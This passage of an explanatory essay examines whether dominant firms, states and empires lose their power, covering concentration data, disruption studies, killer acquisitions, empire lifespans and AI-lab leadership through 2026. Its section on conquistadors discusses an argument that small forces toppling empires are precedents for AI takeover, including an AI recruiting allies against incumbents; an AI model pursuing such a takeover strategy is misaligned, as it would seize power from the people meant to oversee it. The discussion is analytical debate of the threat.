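The top 1% of US corporations grew from about 4,600 firms in 1930 to about 58,000 in 2010, as the total number of corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million, so these figures do not mean that one firm is absorbing the economy. An increase in the number of tiny firms could by itself raise the top 1%'s share, because more firms would then count as part of the top 1%. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by comparing the top 1% with the top 10%, and still found that concentration rose. But they note that studies of only the 20 or so largest firms tend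 to find weaker trends. Large firms can also enter each other's markets, so concentration may fall in the market for a particular product while it rises in the economy as a whole.

The trend also does not prove that size makes firms grow faster. In the example of firms that double or halve at random, concentration rises for a century even though k is 1 and no firm has an advantage. Profits as a share of sales showed no long-term trend either, though they would be expected to rise if large firms had steadily gained the power to overcharge.

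The tax statistics group firms by size without naming them, so they can't show whether the same firms stay at the top. Concentration can rise even while the leaders lose their places:

| Firm | Share at the start | Share 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% |
| B | 25% | 0% (E bought it) |
| C | 20% | 15% |
| D | 15% | 30% |
| E | 10% | 45% |

The top two firms' share rises from 55% to 75%, but neither of the original two is still in the top two. Judged by concentration alone, power would seem to be becoming entrenched, even though the change in leading firms alone would suggest that nobody could hold on to it.

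One explanation for rising concentration, which Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) argue for in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, is that globalisation or new technology can shift sales towards the most productive firms in each industry. These "superstar" firms pay out a smaller share of their income as wages, so workers' share of national income falls as superstars expand. Suppose a superstar pays out 50% of its income as wages and an ordinary firm pays out 70%. If the two firms have equal incomes, workers get 60% of the total. If the superstar grows to 80% of the total, workers get 54%, even though neither firm has changed the share it pays out.

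Using American census data since 1982, Autor and colleagues found that workers' share of income fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. It fell largely because sales moved to firms where that share was lower, and the researchers report similar patterns in other countries. These patterns could arise because leading firms are better, in which case a better newcomer could still replace them. They could also arise if some firms are productive because they are already large, which would make them much harder for a newcomer to replace.

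### Who brings the new ideas

A newcomer usually needs a better product to displace an incumbent. Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimated how much of the growth in American productivity came from new firms and how much from established ones:

| Source of growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 32.5% | 23.0% | 20.8% |
| Incumbents | 67.5% | 77.0% | 79.2% |
| Incumbents' improvements to their own products (included above) | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |

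Creative destruction, by entrants and incumbents together, accounted for only about a quarter of growth. If this is right, most growth comes from firms improving what they already sell, which doesn't directly take products from other firms.

No census lists every firm's products, so Garcia-Macia and colleagues based their estimates on changes in employment. In their model, a firm that improves its own product gains a few jobs, while a firm that takes over a rival's product (creative destruction) gains many and the rival loses many. Too many of the actual changes in employment were small for creative destruction to be the main source of growth. The best-fitting model still produced fewer small changes than the data contain, so its estimate of creative destruction may be too high.

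However, a firm counts as an entrant only for its first five years. Google, founded in 1998, would become an incumbent in 2003, and its later growth would count as incumbents' growth. The table therefore shows that very young firms contribute a modest and shrinking share, but not that old giants contribute the rest.

Another reason young firms contribute less may be that they employ fewer inventors. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) linked patents to the employment records of about 760,000 American inventors. Between 2000 and 2016, the share who worked for large incumbents (firms over 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees) rose from 49% to 57%, while the share at firms no more than five years old fell from 14% to 7.5%. The rate at which inventors started businesses fell by about 44%.

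Akcigit and Goldschlag suggest that incumbents may hire some inventors to keep their ideas off the market. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its product, and an inventor has an idea for a better version that would earn 120 but cost 50 to develop. An entrant that used the idea would make 70 and drive the incumbent out. The incumbent would gain only 20 in revenue by developing it, so it would lose 30. Its best option is to hire the inventor and shelve the idea. It can pay more than the entrant, because it would protect profits of 100, while the entrant would make only 70. This combines the replacement effect with pre-emption, except that the incumbent hires the inventor instead of buying the invention.

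To test this, they matched inventors who joined large incumbents with inventors who joined young firms. The matched inventors were close in age, worked in the same sector and had similar records over the previous four years. Afterwards, those at incumbents earned 12.6% more but applied for about 6% fewer patents, and their patents received about 12% fewer citations from later patents. They were also more likely to cite their own firm's earlier patents, which suggests that they were refining its existing technology.

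Akcigit and Goldschlag don't treat these differences as causal. Inventors who choose a large company may want a steadier job or may already have run out of radical ideas, and neither would show up in their earlier patents. Some may improve products in ways that never lead to a patent. The researchers also couldn't observe shelved ideas, so the lower output could come from shelving or just from large firms being slow and bureaucratic.

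The effect on the whole economy also looks limited. In a rough calculation, Akcigit and Goldschlag estimate that inventors' movement from young firms to incumbents raised patent applications by 0.6% and cut citations by 5.3%. *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) nevertheless treats this movement as one reason higher research spending has brought smaller productivity gains than one might expect.

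### Causes and new technologies

Company records rarely show why a firm disappeared. A firm listed as acquired may have been close to bankruptcy, or growing so fast that it threatened the incumbent that bought it. A failed firm that refused to adopt a new technology looks the same in the records as one that adopted it eagerly and had bad luck.

Long-run averages are also a poor guide to what happens when technology changes suddenly. Suppose 5% of firms disappear in an ordinary year, but a disruptive technology raises this to 20% one year in ten. The average would be 6.5%, which is wrong for both kinds of year. If firms of every age faced the same risk within any given year, Daepp and colleagues could still have found that age made no difference.

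The timing of rising concentration is some evidence that technology contributes to it. Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and most in services and trade afterwards, as computers spread. But economists have also attributed the recent rise to weaker competition policy, an ageing population and low interest rates, and tax statistics alone can't separate these causes.

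Most of these datasets end between 1999 and 2018, before companies began to use large language models. A U.S. Census Bureau article, *Older and Large Firms Produce More Patents but Startups’ Inventions Are More Impactful* (2026), revises the estimated fall in patents among inventors who join incumbents to about 4%, but its inventor data still end in 2016.

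## Studies of industries whose leaders were displaced, or were not

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the management scholar Clayton Christensen began his study of why successful firms fail with the makers of computer disk drives. A friend had told him that geneticists study fruit flies because their generations are short, and disk drive makers came and went faster than firms in almost any other industry.

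### Customers who want more of the same

From the 1970s to the 1990s, the disks inside new drives shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. At first, each new size held less data than the one before, so the established makers' best customers had little use for it. Those makers kept improving their larger drives, which sold at good prices. Newcomers sold the small drives to buyers who cared more about size, such as makers of the first desktop computers, and improved them until the established makers' customers wanted them too.

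Christensen calls such products disruptive innovations. His explanation depends on products improving faster than customers' needs grow. Suppose an established drive holds 100 megabytes, exactly what its customers need, and a new, smaller drive holds 20. Both drives' capacities grow by 50% a year, while customers' needs grow by 20%. After a little over seven years, the small drive holds as much as those customers need. The large one still holds five times as much, but they don't need the extra space, so they choose by price or physical size.

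On this account, firms lose their lead because their managers do what good managers are supposed to do. Loyal customers protect a leader in models of lock-in, but here they also persuade it to invest in the wrong product.

### Why the drive makers waited

The drive makers may also have delayed adopting the new technology for fear of losing sales of their old drives (the replacement effect), while the wish to pre-empt rivals should have encouraged them to adopt it sooner. A difference in the cost of adoption could have had either effect. The economist Mitsuru Igami measured all three forces in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017).

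An earlier draft, Igami (2013), describes the method in detail. Across all sizes of drive, only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. Igami concentrated on the move from 5.25 to 3.5 inches between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed directly. He worked in three steps:

1. From prices and sales, he estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. The more readily they switch, the more of its own old sales an incumbent destroys by selling the new drive.
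2. He worked out what the drives must have cost to make, assuming that each firm chose the output that earned it most. He could then calculate a firm's profit with any number of rivals, which shows how much it gains by moving before they do.
3. He searched for the costs of adopting the new technology that best explained which firms adopted it, waited or quit each year, assuming that they all looked ahead and allowed for their rivals' likely moves.

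He then reran the model, removing one force at a time. The table shows how far incumbents lagged behind entrants, measured as the percentage of entrants that had adopted the new drive minus the percentage of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | Incumbents' lag (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All three forces | 10.3 |
| Incumbents ignore lost sales of old drives | 5.3 |
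| Firms ignore their influence on rivals | 16.5 |
| Incumbents and entrants pay the same to adopt | 51.7 |

In a simulation, Igami split each incumbent into two independent firms, one making old drives and one making new ones, so that the second had no old sales to lose. This removed about half of the incumbents' lag, an estimate the published version raises to at least 57%. Incumbents were late even though adopting the new drive cost them less than half as much as it cost entrants. But entrants also had to pay to set up in business, and Igami thinks they may have been better at the innovation itself.

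A real company could try the same split by letting a new division take customers from the old one. But head office could always step in later to protect the old division, which is the problem Williamson described.

The model assumes that every firm correctly foresaw how demand and production costs would change. In the records, a manager who never noticed the market for small drives would look the same as one who noticed it and chose to wait. The results therefore can't rule out the short-sightedness Christensen describes, but they show that incumbents could have been slow without it.

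### Known parts in a new arrangement

Makers of photolithographic aligners lost their lead even though they spent heavily on new technology. These machines print the circuits of a computer chip by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. They went through four major redesigns, each of which used mostly familiar parts but changed how the parts worked together. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, argue that established firms find this kind of change especially hard to recognise.

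Henderson and Clark gathered data on every project to develop an aligner between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. A different company led the market in each generation:

| Generation | Leader | Leader's share of sales | Share of the previous generation's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt | 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Canon | 67% | none listed |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 21% |
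| First stepper | GCA | 55% | 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon | 70% | 12% |

Henderson and Clark use the example of a company that makes ceiling fans and has expert departments for motors and blades. A portable fan needs the same parts, but their size and weight affect each other in new ways. The two departments will keep talking to each other, but they may unintentionally overlook these new interactions because the company built its meetings and habits around the old design.

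Kasper Instruments made this mistake. In 1973 it supplied about half of the market for contact aligners, which press the mask against the wafer. That year it brought out a machine that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer, to avoid damaging either. The mechanism that set this gap was critical, but Kasper only slightly modified the one from its contact aligners. In those machines the mechanism hardly affects the result, because the mask and wafer touch while the light is on.

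When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed the customers' processing errors, which had been the main cause of trouble with its earlier machines. When Canon introduced an aligner with a redesigned mechanism, a team at Kasper judged it by the old criteria and called it a copy of Kasper's. Kasper left the industry in 1981. GCA later called Nikon's stepper a copy of its own. GCA's engineers worked in departments organised by component, and few were responsible for the interactions between components that made Nikon's machine better.

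Fear of losing old sales doesn't explain these failures, because the incumbents nearly always invested heavily in the next generation of products. More money alone would probably not have saved them. But most of the evidence comes from people who already knew which firms had lost. Kasper also had other problems, including several changes of top management, and Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect they wanted to study.

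Not all the winners were small. Canon and Nikon were new to aligners but were already established camera companies. Kasper was a small firm, so its handicap came from experience with an old design, which organisations of any size can have.

### Checking 77 cases

Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor went on to apply the theory of disruption to dozens of other industries. King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, took 77 of their examples and questioned about 80 experts on them, without mentioning disruption until the end of each interview. They broke the theory into four parts and counted how many cases fitted each:

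- In 53 cases, incumbents had been steadily improving their products.
- In 17, the improvements had gone beyond what customers could use.
- In 47, incumbents had the ability to respond to the newcomer.
- In 48, incumbents lost significant ground.

Only seven cases fitted all four parts. If the parts were unrelated, four or five cases would fit all of them by chance. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later account of the study, points out that the sample should also have favoured the theory. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that supported Christensen.

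Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) argues that this test reads the theory very literally. At most 17 cases could have passed, because the second part failed in the other 60. A looser version of the theory, in which managers sometimes overlook a serious threat, does better. King and Baatartogtokh themselves recommend keeping the theory as a warning, but not as a prediction.

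Their interviews also revealed other reasons why leaders fell. In at least 40% of the cases, economies of scale had grown. Amazon's cost per sale kept falling as it sold more books, while the bookseller Borders needed all of its customers to cover the fixed cost of its large shops. The collapse of Borders is evidence that size helps, because it lost to a rival that could use size better.

In at least 30% of the cases, entrants outnumbered the incumbents. If 10 incumbents and 190 entrants each try one business model, and all have the same chance of finding the best one, an entrant will win 95% of the time. This happened with American fast food after the Second World War and again with online businesses in the 1990s. Incumbents can lose this way without being slow or short-sighted, and the same process would threaten any organisation that can try only a few of the possible ideas.

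Some companies were already weak when the newcomers arrived. American steelmakers had agreed to generous pensions and health care while trade barriers protected them. When the barriers came down, Bethlehem Steel had to support a growing number of retirees with the profits earned by a shrinking workforce.

### Leaders that survived

In 29 of the 77 cases, the incumbents did not lose significant ground. Some used the new technology to support their existing business, and others shared the market with the entrants. A later theory, *Disruptive Timing*, identifies conditions in which an incumbent that can't respond at first can still switch later and coexist with the entrant.

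When digital cameras replaced film, the photography company Fujifilm prospered by using its knowledge of chemicals and information technology to sell coatings, cosmetics and document processing. Many people credit its survival to digital cameras, but according to King and Baatartogtokh it barely recovers its costs on them. Anyone who tracked only its share of the film market would have wrongly concluded that the company had failed.

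In the disk drive industry, which Christensen studied, Seagate overlooked the value of 3.5-inch drives and temporarily lost its lead. The industry later shrank from a dozen global manufacturers to three (Igami and Uetake, 2016), one of which is Seagate. Rapid turnover among leaders can therefore end with a few very secure firms.

Survivals like these attract less attention than collapses, which distorts the evidence. Suppose a new technology appears in 1,000 industries and the leader falls in 100 of them. If researchers study every fall but only one in 50 of the survivals, they will produce 100 studies of failure and 18 of survival. A reader would conclude that leaders fall 85% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Sutton's 45 Japanese industries are a useful check, because he did not choose them for their drama, and no newcomer overtook the leader in any of them.

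The cases still show how a leader can fall, but even a complete list of collapses would leave out the challengers that incumbents removed before anybody had heard of them.

### Buying the challenger

Drug development is one of the few fields where outsiders can follow a project after its owner changes, because patents and clinical trials leave records. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) used data on more than 35,000 American drug projects from 1989 to 2011 to look for incumbents that bought a project to shut it down. They compared acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's existing products to acquired projects that did not.

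Buyers were less likely to continue developing the overlapping projects, but slides by Cunningham and colleagues show that the effect depended on competition. When few existing drugs worked in a similar way, overlap lowered the chance of a further step in development by about two percentage points, on top of the drop that followed acquisitions in general. Overlap had no clear effect when there were many such drugs. This fits the replacement effect, because a company with little competition has more profit to protect.

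Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions were killer acquisitions. They can't observe buyers' motives, so they infer the number from the shortfall in development. Suppose buyers continue 20% of the acquired projects that don't overlap with their own products but only 15% of those that do. Killer acquisitions would explain the difference if they made up a quarter of the overlapping acquisitions and buyers continued 20% of the rest. If a quarter of all acquisitions overlap, killer acquisitions make up about 6% of the total.

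Killer acquisitions tended to fall just below the size at which American companies have to notify the competition authorities. This is hard to explain if buyers were only choosing the better of two similar drugs, though some projects may have ended for innocent reasons like that. The Smith School of Business article *Killer Acquisitions* reports that without such purchases, about 5% more drugs would be in development each year.

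The other 94% of acquisitions also strengthen the incumbent. A buyer that develops a project in good faith may bring a useful drug to patients, but the newcomer that invented it will no longer grow into an independent rival.

The law professors Lemley and Wansley (2025), in *Coopting Disruption*, argue that the largest technology companies systematically co-opt start-ups that could displace them. They write that in twenty years no company has commercialised a new technology in a way that threatens Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. They attribute this to a combination of tactics. The incumbents invest in start-ups, which gives them influence and early information. They also control access to data and networks that start-ups need, lobby for rules that are harder for small companies to follow, and buy any start-up that becomes a serious threat. Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind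 is one of their examples.

Early information may be the most valuable part of investing in an entrant. In the earlier example based on Reinganum's model, a 30% chance of the entrant succeeding was too low to justify the incumbent spending 80 on its own research. If the incumbent learns through a small investment in the entrant that the chance is really 90%, the invention becomes worth 84 to it, and it will then act. This lets the incumbent pre-empt only the few challengers that are likely to succeed.

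The tactics are real, but it's less clear how much they explain why these companies stayed on top. Lemley and Wansley start from five companies that did, so their study has the same selection problem in reverse. Other incumbents may have used the same tactics and failed. The five could also have lasted because of network effects, good products or competition with each other that kept them alert.

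The chance to sell to an incumbent also encourages people to start companies. Igami and Uetake studied a similar trade-off among disk-drive makers, where blocking mergers preserves competition but makes firms worth less to their owners. Their simulations suggest that the best policy is to block mergers once five or fewer firms remain.

### Patents and the courts

A newcomer can also try to shut others out. In 1986 Rodime, a Scottish company that was among the first to make 3.5-inch drives, obtained an American patent on the concept of a drive that size. IBM and several other companies paid for licences. Rodime still decided to stop making drives in 1991, and appeals courts ruled against it in 1995 and 1996. In a 2013 draft, Igami simulated what would have happened if a court had upheld the patent in 1988 and forced every rival to stop. In the simulation, Rodime became a monopolist even though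 it had been failing in the market, and the industry's net benefit to society up to 1998 was 48% lower.

Courts and governments can also open a leader's technology to everyone. The Bell System had a monopoly in American telecommunications, and the government accused it of shutting other companies out of the telephone equipment market. To settle the case in 1956, Bell agreed to license all its existing patents for free. It kept its telephone monopoly and went on making its own equipment.

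*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on closely matched patents from other companies. In their 2017 working paper, the researchers estimated that the settlement increased inventions building on Bell's patents by 17%, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies. This is good evidence that the patents had been holding newcomers back, although patents are an imperfect measure of innovation and Bell was an unusual company.

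The increase was lasting, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. In other industries, a small company could use Bell's inventions and find its own customers. In telecommunications, Bell made equipment itself and was also the main potential buyer of new equipment, so free access to the patents probably did little for a newcomer, which had almost nobody else to sell to.

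## The record of states and empires

Bell had to license its patents because a government could compel it to. No higher authority can reliably compel a state, so states are a harder test of whether power limits itself. According to the reply to Grace that points to the size of governments, some companies might keep nuclear weapons if governments let them, so the modest record of companies may partly reflect what states allow. No government has ruled everybody or lasted forever. According to the same reply, it is plausible, though not probable, that new technology could change both.

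### How often one state dominates its neighbours

Many scholars expect that when one state threatens to dominate, the others will form alliances against it, build up their own forces and copy its methods. Almost all the evidence for this balance-of-power theory comes from modern Europe and the global system that grew out of it. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) therefore collects eight case studies from elsewhere. They cover the Middle East in Assyrian times, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

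In these cases, one state came to dominate "over and over again". Dominating here means effectively controlling other states' foreign policy, with or without annexing them. Some of these systems are famous because an empire absorbed them, which may make domination look more common than it was. But the cases still refute the idea that a balance always forms. Reviewing this literature in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon also sees evidence mounting against balance-of-power theory, but thinks a weak version might survive.

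Alliances against a leader are fragile. Suppose the strongest state has 40% of a region's military strength and four others have 15% each. Together, the four outweigh it by 60 to 40. If the leader wins one of them over with a share of the spoils, its side is ahead by 55 to 45. Each of the four would also prefer the others to do the fighting. They may also disagree about whom to fight, since weakening an old empire can allow a new one to rise.

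The limits on a dominant state's expansion are less clear. Kaufman and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Conquered peoples with a strong identity of their own may keep rebelling. Expansion also brings an empire into contact with new opponents, and tribes on its border may form states to resist it. Russia and the United States entered the European contest from outside and helped to stop states at the centre from dominating.

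The other main candidate explanation is the difficulty of governing at a distance. Suppose an empire has a strength of 100 at its capital and loses 10% of its remaining strength with every 100 kilometres. It can overpower a neighbour with a strength of 30 up to about 1,140 kilometres away. If better roads and officials halve the loss to 5%, its reach roughly doubles, to 2,350 kilometres. The limit therefore depends on technology. Geography alone had no consistent effect in the case studies. The Aegean Sea hindered the Persians in Greece, but the Romans used the whole Mediterranean as a transport route.

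### Whether old empires are more likely to fall

Domination usually ends, and researchers have tried to find out whether the risk grows with age. Arbesman (2011) studied 41 ancient empires that lasted 220 years on average. He found that their lifespans roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of lasting at least t years is

$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

where τ is the average lifespan. The distribution is "memoryless", which means that an empire's age says nothing about how soon it will fall. With τ at 220, an empire of any age has a 63% chance of lasting another century. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the data, which fit the formula closely:

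| Age in years | Empires that reached it | Number the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 26 |
| 200 | 18 | 17 |
| 300 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 6 | 7 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 |

Arbesman suggests that empires must keep adapting to survive, because their neighbours and surroundings keep changing. If so, past success gives no lasting protection. Daepp and colleagues found much the same for companies, whose risk of disappearing barely depended on their age.

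A larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), found instead that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern appeared in two databases, one of 324 states and one of 291, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), so hardly anyone lives far beyond 100, while a few states last much longer than the rest.

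Sample size could explain part of the disagreement. In Arbesman's data, 8 of the 18 empires that lasted 200 years fell within the next century. With so few cases, the true risk could be anywhere between about 25% and 66%, so a moderate rise with age would be easy to miss. But Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average, and again found no significant departure from an exponential distribution. He points out that passing this test doesn't prove that the distribution is right. He also took the average from the same data, which makes a good fit easier to achieve.

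Missing records could make states seem more likely to fall as they get older, even if their risk stays constant. Suppose 1,000 states form and 38% of the survivors fall in every century. In the first century, 380 fall. If half of those 380 left no trace, historians would know of 810 states, of which 190 fell in their first century. The risk would seem to rise from 23% in the first century to 38% in the second.

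The results also depend on what counts as one state. Rome lasts 400 years in Arbesman's list, but more than a thousand in Ciliberti's, which counts it together with Byzantium. In Scheffer and colleagues' data, a state can end because a new elite takes over, even if the population and institutions survive. The power a state held can therefore outlast it, as a company's can when it disappears in a merger. Still, none of the three studies found that states become safer as they get older.

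### Whether size brings empires down

Most empires are still large when they end, so slow decline is a poor description of the typical fall. Ciliberti measured size by counting the modern countries within each empire's borders. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew, stayed at their greatest size and then collapsed. Longer-lived ones shrank over roughly the last fifth of their existence, but not to a small remnant.

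Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, blame the growing burden of administration. In their model, an empire's territory x changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1-e^{\alpha t}\right)$$

where t is the number of years since its peak, r is its early growth rate and α is the rate at which the burden grows. For the British Empire, they estimate that r is 1.3% a year, α is 7% and the peak came in 1923. On these figures, the empire was growing by 1.3% a year in 1873 and shrinking by 4% in 1943 and 21% in 1963. The British Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. That is 5–7% a year, close to the estimate of α.

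The curve fits 14 empires well, but all 14 declined. Roman and colleagues left out Rome, the Ottoman Empire and six others because their histories don't follow a single rise and fall. They also smoothed out some sudden losses, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, when Brazil became independent. The burden in the equation grows with time, not territory, so an empire that stopped expanding would decline on the same schedule. Even a perfect fit would therefore be poor evidence that size caused the decline.

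Size could also change the way an empire falls. In the simulation *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, about 30% of states collapse from within when their elites outnumber the positions available to them, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires all collapse from within, because no neighbour is strong enough to conquer them. But the model assumes that every farming state eventually faces such a crisis, so an empire too big to conquer can end only this way.

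Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, model factions that either accept the existing order or start a costly rebellion. Their model predicts that a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power, because political inequality has built up by then and a little discontent can bring the state down. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test this prediction, but if it is right, it would help explain why an empire might fall while it still looks strong.

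In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson proposed a slower kind of decay, often called institutional sclerosis. He argued that stable societies accumulate interest groups whose lobbying for special treatment makes the economy less flexible. Suppose a group that makes up 1% of the population can win a rule worth 10 to its members that costs society 100. The members bear only 1 of the 100, so they gain 9 by lobbying. One such rule does little harm, but a country may accumulate thousands over a century of peace.

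Olson used the theory to explain why West Germany and Japan grew faster than Britain after the Second World War. He argued that defeat had destroyed many of their old interest groups. But both countries also had factories to rebuild and American technology to copy, so they would have grown quickly anyway.

### Central direction and new technology

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes a related argument in his book *How Progress Ends* and in the IMF article that contrasts Zelenograd with Silicon Valley. He argues that central direction works well while a country is catching up, largely by copying, and badly once it has to find new technology for itself. Soviet planners could run standardised factories. But when technology was changing unpredictably, they had no benchmark for telling a badly run factory from one with a hard task, and they lacked the local knowledge that Friedrich Hayek thought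 no planner could gather. The economist Paul Samuelson had expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States, but it collapsed just as the computer revolution took off.

Japan had private companies, but banks, suppliers and manufacturers coordinated closely. By 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. About two thirds of Japanese research went into better ways of making things, while American companies concentrated on new products. Frey thinks this focus became a weakness when the most valuable innovations moved from hardware to software. American competition policy had meanwhile made it easier for new companies to compete by pressing IBM to sell software separately from its machines and by breaking up the telephone company AT&T.

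Slower growth after catching up doesn't prove that a country's institutions have become rigid. Suppose the leading country grows by 2% a year, and a follower grows by 2% plus 5% of the gap between them, measured as a share of the follower's output. At half the leader's output, the follower grows by 7%. At 90%, it grows by 2.6%, even if its institutions have not changed. Falling behind again is better evidence of rigidity, and Japan did fall behind in the 1990s, but it also had a property crash and an ageing population.

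There are also clear counterexamples. Frey mentions that the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and put the first person in space. The United States government built the first atomic bomb. Nikon, a product of the Japanese system, beat American companies at making the advanced machines that print computer chips. The government projects had definite goals, and it was easy to tell whether they had reached them. Central direction may therefore do badly mainly when nobody knows which inventions will matter, as with personal computers and the internet.

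A government could try to combine the advantages of both by leaving its most inventive companies alone. Frey describes something like this in China, where firms without strong political connections, such as the AI company DeepSeek, have been the most innovative. But the government can withdraw their freedom whenever its priorities change, so they devote money and attention to political allies. This is Williamson's problem of selective intervention at the scale of a country. If Frey is right, a highly centralised state can catch up with a leader more easily than it can stay ahead.

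### When a small force topples an empire

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay that these conquests are precedents for an AI takeover. The invaders began with a tiny share of the world's resources and knew little about the places they attacked. Their technology and strategy were better, but not overwhelmingly so.

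Critics replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed an Aztec ruler during the war. An epidemic may also have killed the Inca emperor whose sons were fighting over the succession when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo later accepted that the lesson might hold mainly in times of disruption. The objection about disease applies less to his third example, the Portuguese seizure of key ports around the Indian Ocean, because the invaders had no such advantage there.

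The small size of Cortés's force is also misleading, because tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought beside him and he absorbed most of a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. His allies wrongly expected to keep a privileged position after the victory. Defenders of the comparison reply that an AI could find allies in the same way. That is a fair answer, but the lesson is then that a newcomer may not need to be stronger than an empire if it can turn the empire's subjects and neighbours against it.

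The conquistadors did not keep most of what they won. Rival Spaniards killed Pizarro in 1541, and his brother later led a revolt against the Spanish crown, which defeated and executed him. Spain then ruled much of the Americas for nearly three centuries. The conquistadors' forces were small, but a large kingdom backed them, much as Canon and Nikon were already established companies when they entered the market for aligners.

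Other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom only four eventually reached Mexico. One success is enough to prove that a small force can bring down an empire, but estimating how likely that is would require a count of all the attempts.

The absence of a world empire is weak evidence for the same reason. Regular voyages have linked the continents for only about five centuries. If each century had carried a 10% chance that one state would come to dominate the world, the chance of reaching the present without a world empire would still have been 59%. There is also no reason to think that the chance is the same today, when orders can cross the world in a fraction of a second, as it was in the age of sail.

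## Leaders and newcomers in the AI industry, 2022 to 2026

A company can lose its lead in AI within weeks, much faster than empires, which rise and fall over centuries. In 2017 Google looked likely to dominate the field. Its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it had far more money and computing hardware than any start-up. But OpenAI, a start-up founded in 2015, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and no rival overtook its next model, GPT-4, for almost a year.

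### Who has led, and for how long

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 gets about 126. The table takes the models that led Epoch AI's list and groups them by company.

| Leader | From | Model that took the lead | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 50 weeks |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 6 weeks |
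| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 28 weeks |
| Google | late March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2–3 weeks |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3 | 31 weeks |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 26 weeks |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | at least 9 weeks |
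| OpenAI | autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | until 9 November |
| Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | about a week before OpenAI drew level |

The last two rows rely on Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, which put Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169. On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

Individual models lose the lead quickly, but company leadership has been much steadier. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to early June 2026, 17 more models took the lead, and they typically held it for about seven weeks. Eight of these were OpenAI models that replaced another OpenAI model. Only three companies led during this period, and OpenAI did so for 86% of it.

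Some changes of leader are too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and its estimates shift slightly when it adds new data. Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in its September 2026 analysis but 0.3 points behind in its other list. The choice of tests also affects the ranking. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes a week in September 2026 in which Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's rival index shrank from five points to zero. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests twice that week. At the tied score, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63.

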